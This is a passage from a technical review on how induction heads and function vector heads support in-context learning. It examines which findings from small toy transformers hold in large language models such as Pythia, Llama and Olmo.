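They applied this to 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, none of the top 2% of heads by this score were among the top 2% of induction heads, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated, and a typical function vector head still had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads.

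This correlation affects ablation results. Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their output with its average, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Disabling induction heads lowered accuracy more than disabling random heads. But when they spared the top function vector heads, this difference disappeared in models with more than a billion parameters. Disabling function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

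The correlation may also explain an earlier result by Crosbie and Shutova, who found that removing a small share of induction heads cut the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. Some of the heads they removed could have been function vector heads too.

By contrast, the late-token advantage depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot learning. A conclusion that is correct for a small model may therefore not hold for a larger one.

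These results are weaker evidence against the small-network experiments than they might seem, because many of the test tasks come from a collection by Todd and colleagues in which the answer is often missing from the prompt. When the task is to name a country's capital, for example, an induction head can't copy the capital from a prompt that doesn't contain it. The results do still count against using label retrieval as a model of few-shot learning in general.

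Induction heads may still help function vector heads to develop. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight published training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had first been induction heads, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a step toward the function vector mechanism, but some function vector heads never had high induction scores. Testing the idea requires changing the training itself.

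### Training a model to copy less

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on 41.7 billion tokens of text. They left out of the loss any token that an induction head could have predicted because it completed a pair already present in the context. These tokens made up 31.7% of the text and remained in the model's input. The researchers call this method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

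The HAPAX model's accuracy at copying repeated random sequences ended up 66% below that of an ordinary model. A model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random copied almost as well as the ordinary model. After 5,000 steps, its accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks that require the model to produce its own answer, with five examples each. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears in the examples by chance. They also made a second version of the prompts that excluded the correct answer from the examples.

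| | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with over 80% of attention on the match | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy, all 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Accuracy, right answer excluded from examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Accuracy, three sentence-level tasks | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Same three tasks, right answer excluded | 4.7% | 18.1% |

Few-shot learning thus persisted despite a large loss of copying. Both models also began to improve at about the same time on the prompts that did not contain the right answer, so this kind of ICL does not require induction heads to appear abruptly. Function vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model. The sentence-level tasks show how much a test can depend on copying even when its designers meant it to measure something else.

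The HAPAX model's lead on prompts where the right answer was missing from the context needs more caution, because a habit of avoiding tokens already in the context would help on exactly those prompts. Training never rewarded this model for repetition, and its accuracy at repeating natural text fell over time. Its accuracy was also low in absolute terms, at about 6% on translation, and it could still copy to some extent. A second version that left out 52.5% of the tokens copied even less and did worse on the ordinary prompts, though it also lost more of the training signal unrelated to copying. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results to the main one.

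The same experiment shows that the sudden rise in late-token advantage that Olsson and colleagues measured reflects the model learning to copy, not acquiring ICL in general. The advantage rose suddenly in the ordinary model but not in the HAPAX model. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only from tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared in the ordinary model too.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention. They mixed sequences of 20 random tokens and their repetitions into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, adding fewer as training went on and keeping total compute fixed. This made induction heads more active but barely changed few-shot results. On 14 standard benchmarks, the largest model scored 24.3% with the best of the three mixtures and 24.2% with natural text alone. On 19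 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the largest model did best without the added sequences.

Disabling the top 2% of induction heads in each layer did the most relative damage in models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that adding the sequences to the training data produced more copying heads but made the models depend less on any one of them. A high induction score can therefore be a poor measure of a head's importance.

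Suppressing copying in a pretrained model doesn't teach it to compose answers either. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) continued the ordinary pretraining of SmolLM2, a family of small language models, and tested them on prompts where the right answer had to be composed but the models tended to copy a similar one. In one run, a training penalty on ten attention heads that favoured the copied answer made them almost stop attending to it. The 360-million-parameter model still preferred the copied answer and never produced the right one. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, adding 3% synthetic practice to the training text soon reversed the preference for copying, but a billion tokens of natural passages that defined a term and later used it did not.

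### When induction heads form in natural text

*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports a jump in language-model training similar to the one in Reddy's network. The training loss falls quickly at first, but the ability to copy from the context lags behind and then improves abruptly. Regularisation, which includes penalties on large weights, sped up or strengthened copying. This broadly agrees with the result from the 12-layer image network, where a moderate weight penalty preserved ICL.

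The timing depends on the training set-up in a way that the small networks would not have predicted. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes and context lengths and found that induction heads begin to form after a number of updates close to

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here B is the number of sequences per update, not burstiness, and C is the number of tokens per sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts about 2,800 updates. Its predictions correlated closely with the observed values (r = 0.986), and model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models of up to 350 million parameters themselves and used published Pythia checkpoints for the larger ones.

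Doubling the context length reduces the number of updates needed by about 35%. In the theories of label retrieval, longer contexts instead delay retrieval, in proportion to N or even N². Aoyama and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. A longer passage of text gives the model more tokens to learn from in each update and contains more repetitions, which outweighs the greater difficulty of finding the match. A retrieval task with one query also gets harder as the context grows, but has neither benefit. If one counts tokens instead of updates, language models also show some delay, because doubling the context raises the number of tokens needed by about 30%.

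### Burstiness and word frequency

Aoyama and colleagues also tested burstiness in natural text. They kept batch size and context length constant and varied the share of passages in which a pair of neighbouring tokens occurred more than once. More repetition led to stronger induction heads but did not make them appear significantly earlier. When only 30% of passages contained repetition, induction heads did not form. Chan and colleagues' main finding, that repetition within a sequence favours retrieval, therefore holds for the formation of induction heads in language models.

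A second experiment separated two aspects of repetition. *Frequency* is how often a token recurs in the sequence, and *reliability* is how often the same token follows it when it recurs. Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the pair statistics of English and trained 60 models on different combinations of frequency and reliability.

Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Heads formed when 10% of tokens repeated an earlier token and 90% of these repeats had the same successor as before. They did not form when 90% of tokens were repeats and 10% of these had the same successor, although the number of repeated pairs was the same. In Reddy's standard task, a matching item always has the right label, so reliability is 100%. The small-network experiments therefore tested only the most favourable level of reliability, although differences in reliability matter a good deal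 in language.

Zipf's law had a smaller effect. In fully artificial languages, the distribution of word frequencies mattered only when there was barely enough repetition for heads to form. When repetition had a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, heads formed only in the language that had Zipfian word frequencies, word categories, and words that each depended on the previous one. With much more repetition, heads formed under every frequency distribution as long as neighbouring words depended on each other.

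These experiments measured induction heads but not what the models had memorised. So they leave open whether Chan and colleagues' more striking claim, that the two strategies can coexist when the training data follows Zipf's law, holds in language models.

### Memorisation and rare tokens

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) used Pythia models of all sizes and their checkpoints to examine whether ICL is more than recall of the training text. In the simplest of their six tasks, the prompt contains a sequence of random tokens, then other random tokens, then the start of the first sequence again, which the model has to continue. Such sequences are very unlikely to occur in any training text, yet the models completed them, so they were not simply recalling text from training.

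The models did worse when the sequences consisted of rarer tokens. An ideal induction head would copy every token equally well, and random Gaussian vectors are all alike in this respect. Niu and colleagues conclude that ICL in language models goes beyond memorisation but is not a general procedure that works regardless of the tokens. The ability seemed to appear abruptly on the simple pattern tasks but grew gradually and predictably on harder ones. Niu and colleagues caution that the abruptness may be due to the gaps between checkpoints.

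### Does in-context learning fade in language models?

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024), the closest test of transience, studied grammar in the MultiBERTs, language models that learn by filling in blanked-out words. At many checkpoints during training, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell nouns from adjectives in sentences of the form "The dog is happy", using the model's internal vectors for those words.

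Anand and colleagues then replaced the noun and the adjective with random vectors, so that only a word's position in the sentence indicated its class. The classifier's accuracy on these vectors rose early in training and fell to chance by the end. Pythia-1.4B also lost the ability to infer class from position. For ordinary words, the advantage of using the context faded too, faster for common words than for rare ones. They suspect that common words' own vectors come to encode the class sooner because training updates them more often.

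This resembles the decline that Singh and colleagues found in their image network, but the evidence is indirect. The classifier learned from ordinary sentences, in which the word alone usually determines its class. As the words' vectors became more informative, the classifier may have come to rely on them even if information about the sentence was still present. The researchers could test the network's own answers in a small artificial version of the task. There, the network's ability to handle random vectors also faded, though it still made some use of context for familiar words. Regularly resetting the word vectors during training prevented this decline.

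There is still no evidence that few-shot label retrieval appears and then disappears during language-model pretraining. Yin and Steinhardt instead found that few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models kept rising until the end of training. Individual induction heads weakened in their models and in the ordinary model of Şahin and colleagues, but few-shot learning did not. One possible reason is that text always contains names and phrases that a model can predict only from context, whereas in the image experiments a model could solve every training sequence from memory. Singh and colleagues also found that ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly when the data was burstier.

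### Flipped labels

Prompts with altered labels can make the context conflict with what a language model has memorized, much as the Flip test of Singh and colleagues does for the image network, but the two tests are less similar than they seem.

Min and colleagues used random labels, which contain no consistent rule, so the small loss of accuracy they found shows mainly that models can answer without relying on which example has which label. On the Flip test, by contrast, the swapped label is the right answer, and a network that ignores the pairing gets no credit. A closer analogue to the Flip test would be a sentiment prompt in which every positive review is labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive".

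Wei and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Niu and colleagues, found that smaller language models depend heavily on the meaning of labels, while large ones can also learn from examples with unrelated labels. In the image network, the balance between context and memory shifted with training time, but in language models it shifts with size, and researchers usually compare finished models. The network of Singh and colleagues also learned an arbitrary pairing between each label and one character, whereas a language model has seen "positive" in many other contexts. Finally, a review in a prompt is at most similar in sentiment to the query, while the Flip test includes another drawing of the same character.

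Another test by Anand and colleagues is the nearest equivalent that follows a language model through training. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", a word's position suggests a different word class from its usual one. As training went on, the MultiBERTs' internal vectors increasingly reflected the word's usual class, the same direction of change as on the Flip test.

Niu and colleagues designed a conflict that a model cannot resolve by copying. The model is told to suppose that two countries swap capitals, is given the first country's new capital and has to name the second's. To answer, it must recall the first country's real capital, which does not appear in the prompt, and assign it to the second country. In the Flip test, the network only has to copy a label from the context, so success on one test does not imply success on the other.

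### Recall scores as a guide to architecture

Arora and colleagues traced most of the gap between transformers and attention-free language models to recall. Since then, recall tasks have become a way to compare new architectures with little compute before anyone trains a full language model. For example, *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks* (Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger, 2026) ranked recurrent networks by average accuracy on four synthetic tasks, including in-context recall, and also tested them on language. One of the paper's two designs failed at tracking a series of permutations, while the other solved it with as few as 200,000 parameters. The choice of synthetic tasks can therefore affect which architecture ranks highest.

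Training settings can matter just as much. In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) did more than 3,000 training runs on two tasks, copying a whole string and Arora and colleagues' version of associative recall, which has many queries per sequence. On the recall task, transformers succeeded over a wide range of learning rates. The attention-free networks Mamba and Hyena scored close to zero at most learning rates and almost perfectly within a narrow range, which the earlier comparison could easily have missed.

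With finer tuning, Mamba solved long sequences that had seemed to require a much larger internal state. A network may therefore score low on recall because it is hard to train, not because it lacks the capacity. The same may be true of attention-free networks that did badly on related tasks, such as Gaussian Match-and-Copy. Even with finer tuning, Hyena lagged behind transformers when its layers were narrow.

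Depth also changed the ranking. With one layer, the transformer did no better than guessing, while a well-tuned Mamba solved the task. Adding a simple convolution over neighbouring tokens allowed the one-layer transformer to solve it too, presumably because the convolution acted as a previous-token head. Without the convolution, the transformer failed, but its loss still dropped in a way that resembled the formation of an induction head. A sudden drop in loss is therefore weak evidence for an induction head unless other tests confirm that one has formed.

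*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended an argument from synthetic tasks to full pretraining. Recurrent layers are weak at recall because they compress the past into a fixed-size state, while transformers are weak at tracking step-by-step changes, such as those to the variables in a running program. The researchers proved that a hybrid of the two can express tasks that neither can express alone, and confirmed on synthetic data that it can learn them. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size and training.

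The hybrid model matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and its loss on web text with 35% fewer. After the first stage of training, the hybrid was better at maths but slightly worse at code, and after the second it led in every main category. On RULER, a test of long contexts, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens against 70.9 for Olmo 3. Much of this lead came from a different method of extending the context, and with Olmo 3's method the hybrid scored 76.9. At 4,000 tokens, it did slightly worse than Olmo 3 with either method.

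Results on synthetic tasks had thus suggested a design that worked at scale. But Merrill and colleagues write that it is not obvious why a model's ability to express certain formal problems should improve its score on a test like MMLU, and they develop a separate theory to explain it. Recall scores alone would not have led to this design, since three quarters of its layers are of a type known to be weak at recall. These layers replaced ones that could attend only to nearby tokens, and the remaining attention layers may be enough for long-distance retrieval. Comparing one pair of models also cannot show how well recall scores rank architectures in general.

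### Several circuits for one task

A language model that solves a task the way a small network does may not do so for every example. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using four tasks that researchers often use to find circuits. They wrote 32 variants that changed the wording, complexity or subject matter, but not the task. The models were GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

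For each variant, the researchers found the 5% of a model's connections that mattered most, called the circuit. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained when only the circuit worked normally. A circuit transfers to another variant if it does about as well there as that variant's own circuit.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
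| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding numbers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Finding who received something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Transfer in one direction may mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that the two overlap. The seven pairs with no transfer are the clearest evidence for different mechanisms within one task.

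The repeated sequences, the standard test for induction heads, transferred every time, though there were only three variants per model. The box task is closer to label retrieval because the model has to pick one pair out of several. A typical prompt lists the contents of some boxes ("The key is in box D"), followed by a question about what one of them contains. But the object comes before the box in the list, so an induction head that copies what followed the earlier mention of the box would give the wrong answer.

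In this task, the mechanism also depended on position. In Qwen, the circuit for the first object in the list recovered 93% of the model's preference when the question was about that object, but only 27% when it was about the eighth. Position can therefore affect both how a model retrieves an answer and how accurately.

A circuit that reproduces a model's answers on average may combine several circuits, each of which handles only some of the examples. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box problems, the usual method returned one circuit for Llama that recovered 92% of the model's preference on addition and 70% on the boxes. The circuit found on addition alone was useless for the boxes. The combined circuit consisted almost entirely of connections from the circuits found on each task separately, with no sign of a new shared mechanism.

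## How far a small-task result supports claims about large models

Only some findings from small networks also hold in language models. Induction heads form in both, for example, but longer contexts make them form later in label retrieval and after fewer updates in text. A finding has *external validity* if it holds outside the setting in which researchers obtained it. This depends a lot on the design of the experiment, and the table compares seven designs.

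| Study | Inputs | What memory can supply | Main network | Behaviour reproduced | Proposed mechanism | Language model tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy | Gaussian items, 32 labels | every label | two attention layers, then a classifier | shift between IWL and ICL, sudden jump | induction head learned in nested steps | no |
| Nguyen and Reddy | Gaussian items joined to their labels | every label | one attention layer, then an MLP | sharp threshold, fading | race between independent circuits | no |
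| Singh and colleagues (2025) | drawings of characters | every label | two attention layers, no MLP | ICL that appears and fades | shared second layer, contested first layer | no |
| *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* | new random vectors in every sequence | nothing | two attention layers, no MLP | sudden formation of an induction head | three strengths that grow in a fixed order | no |
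| Wu and colleagues | Gaussian items, some with two labels | labels of training classes | two to ten attention layers | preference for certain positions | causal mask, position encoding and training data | no |
| Minegishi and colleagues | Gaussian items, three label tables | the three tables, but not which one applies | two attention layers, then a classifier | learning a task in steps | a different circuit in each phase | attention patterns in GPT2-XL |
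| Zhao and Inoue | vectors with 16 attributes | labels of all values, but not which attribute counts | one or two attention layers | answers missing from the context | narrowing the labels, then generalised induction | no |

All seven tasks present a list of labelled items and end with one query. Several also started from a behaviour already seen in a larger network. Nguyen and Reddy, for instance, looked for a minimal setting in which the switch from memorising to retrieving still occurs. They would presumably have kept looking if the switch had not appeared, so the resemblance between their network and a 12-layer one is weak evidence by itself. Their threshold exponent is much better evidence, because they predicted it from separate experiments before measuring it.

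Several conclusions each depend on a single design choice. Whether in-context learning fades depends on the weight penalty in Nguyen and Reddy's network, and in Singh and colleagues' experiments it depends on the matching drawings. Putting an item and its label in separate tokens changes how learning time grows with context length. Wu and colleagues' U-shaped curve came mostly from the position of the answers in training. Whether a network improves in one jump or in several phases, as Minegishi and colleagues found, depends on whether it has to copy a label or infer a task.

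### Four claims that are easy to run together

Suppose a small network appears to retrieve labels with an induction head. A researcher might use this result to support any of four claims:

1. A transformer can compute in this way.
2. Training finds this solution under certain conditions.
3. This particular network uses it.
4. Language models use it.

One working example is enough to show that a transformer *can* compute in a particular way, even if its weights are set by hand. For example, Reddy's minimal model has an induction head built in and solves the task. Philosophers of science call this a how-possibly explanation, in contrast to a how-actually explanation, which describes what really happens. Showing that a transformer *cannot* do something is harder, because it requires a proof, or at least failures across a wide range of settings.

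To show that training finds the solution, researchers need many runs with different random seeds and a count of the failures. When every label was in the context, Reddy's minimal model learned to retrieve in only some runs, so a single run could have suggested either that training finds the solution or that it doesn't. A proof can replace repeated runs, but only under the conditions it assumes. The proof in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* covers training that starts with all weights at zero, which the paper uses as an approximation to small random weights.

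To show that a particular network uses the mechanism, researchers have to change the suspected part of the trained network and compare the effect with that of changing other parts. Singh and colleagues did this when they removed the first layer's input to the second and swapped layers between checkpoints. Attention patterns are not enough evidence, and neither is a simpler model with the same learning curve, because plain MLPs also move from IWL to ICL on Reddy's task.

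Theorists have proved that pruning a large enough random transformer can yield an approximation of any given smaller one. Therefore, even if the few connections left after pruning can do a task by themselves, the full network may not rely on them.

Very small networks can be analysed more completely. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* calculates all the attention scores of its first transformer from the weights, which gives a description of the transformer's behaviour on every possible input, including untested ones.

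To support the claim about language models, researchers need to intervene in several pretrained models, using natural prompts. To say how much ICL depends on induction heads, they also need to measure the size of the effect. Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence for the largest models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* nevertheless credits them in its introduction with tracing most of transformers' ICL abilities to induction heads, which treats a hypothesis as a finding. Later experiments by Yin and Steinhardt and by Şahin and colleagues cast doubt on that hypothesis for few-shot learning.

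### Which simplifications could overturn which conclusions

A simplification matters little if the result holds without it. Philosophers of science use robustness analysis to look for results that several models share even though each simplifies differently. The link between more classes and more retrieval is fairly robust in this sense, since it appears with images and random vectors, and in deep and shallow networks. But this method can't test simplifications that all the models share, and retrieval tasks tend to have six in common.

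The conclusion that varied training data lead a network to retrieve answers from the context may not hold if the context isn't guaranteed to contain the answer. When Reddy mixed in any share of sequences without this guarantee, the small network always memorised instead.

The guarantee also makes copying look sufficient. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example from the layer of Llama 3 70B with the strongest induction behaviour, using prompts that asked for people's occupations. The label "Researcher" was among the examples for "Geoffrey Hinton", but "Athlete" was not among those for "Michael Jordan", and in that second case the induction heads passed on almost nothing from the examples. Someone looking only at these heads would predict that the examples don't help, and the paper presents the case as a counterexample to that kind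 of prediction. A single pair of prompts is weak evidence, but the larger tests by Cho and colleagues support the same conclusion.

In most of these tasks the network is trained only on its answer to the query, while a language model is trained on its prediction of every token. This difference could change the order in which the parts of an induction head develop. In the retrieval task, attention to the previous token develops last. In text, the previous token helps to predict the next one, which could lead a language model to learn this attention early. Training on every prediction could also stop learning time from growing with context length, as some of the Markov-chain experiments suggest.

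The proof that 19 numbers describe all the weights relies on random Gaussian vectors having no preferred direction. But some words resemble each other, and some are far more common than others, so a language model may match some tokens more strongly and learn to match them at different times. This would make the sudden jump more gradual. Niu and colleagues found that Pythia models copy rare tokens less well than common ones, which a single matching strength for all tokens cannot explain.

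Reddy marks each position with a one-hot code, a list of 65 numbers in which one is 1 and the rest are 0, and Zhao and Inoue do the same with 32 numbers. These codes never overlap, so a matrix with large entries just beside its diagonal is enough to make each token attend to the previous one. With another encoding, retrieval may develop at a different time or, as in some versions of the two-layer image network, not at all. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* also proposes that some encodings could speed up retrieval by shortening the effective context, and that burstiness may work the same way by bringing items of one class closer together, but it tests neither idea.

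**Few or no MLPs.** The same paper leaves out MLPs because they are "neither necessary nor useful for the task at hand". This is reasonable when there is nothing to memorise, but when there is, the absence of MLPs could determine what replaces retrieval. Singh and colleagues' network without MLPs ended up with CIWL, but a variant with MLPs behaved differently. The networks in Reddy and in Nguyen and Reddy do have an MLP, but only after the last attention layer, where it cannot change what attention compares. Zhao and Inoue say that MLPs within the layers could either support or disrupt the proposed operations.

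The difference between learning one task and learning many at once matters most for the account of memorisation and retrieval as a race. In Nguyen and Reddy's network, whichever circuit removes the error first leaves the other with nothing to learn from. A model trained on text always has some error left, so neither strategy is likely to shut the other out completely. Nguyen and Reddy warn that larger models may contain many sub-circuits, and that natural tasks may not allow a clear distinction between memorising and generalising. Their account may still explain how quickly each ability develops, even if it does not predict a single winner.

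### The dispute over toy tasks

These simplifications are part of a wider dispute in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying their internal parts. Defenders of toy tasks compare them with Mendel's peas and laboratory mice. Peas do not represent all living things, but Mendel could cross them, count the offspring and see a regularity that a more complicated organism would have hidden. Mice allow controlled experiments, even though many treatments that work in mice fail in people. Similarly, researchers can trace every step in a small network, learn what a full explanation looks like, and then ask which principles hold in larger networks.

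The analogy is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a result just because the network is small. But common ancestry gives biologists an independent reason to expect mice to resemble people. Biologists also tested Mendel's rules in other species and found exceptions. A two-layer network trained on random vectors shares a language model's architecture and training method but not its data, and the data decided much of the outcome in these experiments.

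Critics accept that small networks are a good source of hypotheses, but they complain that people drawn to elegant theories often never check whether those hypotheses hold in the models they care about. Most of the studies in the table don't include this check, though Zhao and Inoue ask for one.

Small networks supply the precise claims that a check on a large model needs. Şahin and colleagues could remove the training signal for copying because earlier work on two-layer networks had shown exactly which tokens an induction head can predict. The small-network result and the check on a large model can also come from different papers. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note recent calls for claims that are both falsifiable and reproducible. Small tasks meet that standard well, since other researchers can repeat an experiment with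 hundreds of seeds using little compute. The results can establish what a transformer can compute and what training finds under stated conditions, but a claim about language models still has to be checked in those models.

A third view is that studying a large model on a narrow set of prompts can mislead as well. Large models seem to store many features in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Other kinds of text may activate circuits that share parts with the one under study, so an explanation that fits one kind of prompt may fail on others. Some people who hold this view prefer to train a toy model on the narrow task. Their explanation is then more likely to be true of the model they studied, and the need to show that it is relevant to larger models is obvious.

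A very small case shows how the problem can arise. Suppose a one-layer transformer has learned four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and has to predict the last letter. Neither of the first two letters is enough by itself, but two attention heads can solve the task:

- One head attends to B if it is present, and then adds nothing to the prediction. Otherwise it attends to C or D, and predicts T for C and F for D.
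- The other head attends to A if it is present, and then adds nothing. Otherwise it attends to C or D, and predicts F for C and T for D.

A researcher who tests only strings that begin with A will find that C leads to T and D leads to F, and that disabling the second head changes nothing. This explanation fits every string tested but fails on every string that begins with B.

Researchers can guard against this by testing a circuit on other prompts, as Rai and colleagues did. Narrow prompts are appropriate for a narrow question, such as why a model made a particular strange mistake. Training a toy model on the narrow task does not reveal what the narrow prompts leave out. A network trained only on the strings that begin with A could do its task without the second head, so even a perfect explanation of that network would not help explain the other two strings.

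### Five ways in which a mechanism can generalise

Even after a check in a language model, researchers have to decide what counts as finding the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes *idiographic* research, which describes an individual case, from *nomothetic* research, which looks for general rules. A list of attention heads can be a sufficient description of one model. But the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the list itself cannot carry over to another model. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms in different models can correspond:

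- *Functional*: the components do the same job.
- *Positional*: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- *Developmental*: they appear at a similar point in training.
- *Relational*: they interact with other components in a similar way.
- *Configurational*: they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights or internal vectors.

Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary, though the other kinds of correspondence make it more plausible that two circuits are the same. One objection is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in every new model, so nobody will need to generalise from one model to another. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the models are alike and how they differ.

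To try out the scheme, Trott studied previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine random seeds for each size. Trott ran each model on sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in its training, measured the average share of each head's attention that went from a token to the one just before it, and tracked the highest value in each model over training.

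Strong attention to the previous token consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens of text. A single curve that depended only on the number of training steps accounted for 95% of the variation across all 36 models. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

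The location of the heads varied much more. In the smallest model, they formed in the third layer with some seeds and in the fourth with others. Across sizes, Trott found only some tendency for the heads to form in the middle layers.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that stay low and then rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. The models also had the same training data, batch size and context length. Aoyama and colleagues found that batch size and context length largely determine when induction heads begin to form, so part of the regularity may come from these shared settings. Trott says the choice of similar models was deliberate, because a mechanism that generalises at all should generalise at least this far. The study measured only where the heads attend and did not test how they contribute to the models' predictions.

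The central claim of *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* is that an induction head forms as three strengths grow in order: output, then matching, then attention to the previous token. The five correspondences can be applied to this claim.

The functional correspondence between small-task models and large language models is good for copying, since language models also have induction heads. It is much weaker for few-shot learning, which in larger models depends more on function vector heads. The term "induction head" has also been used loosely. Olsson and colleagues say they at first applied it to heads in "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together".

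A two-layer network can only put the previous-token head in the first layer and the induction head in the second, so only their order can generalise to large models. Trott's results suggest that a more exact prediction of their positions would fail anyway.

The small task predicts that matching begins before previous-token attention sharpens, but whether this holds in larger models is still open. In Pythia, previous-token attention and induction heads both appear after roughly 1,000 steps, which fits the idea that they develop together. The checkpoints are too far apart to show which comes first. Previous-token attention is useful in text for other reasons, so it could easily sharpen before matching begins.

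Relational evidence is stronger because ablations showed that large models rely on induction circuits to continue walks on a graph. But copying in small language models also depended on MLPs. The network trained on random vectors had no MLPs, so studying it could not have revealed their role in the circuit.

The configurational prediction is the most exact and probably the least likely to hold in large models. In the simplified network, each layer's output has its own separate space, and one number sets how strongly the query matches any item. Language models fit far more information into a limited number of dimensions, and their tokens are not interchangeable. Comparing how strongly an induction head matches common and rare tokens would test the prediction directly.
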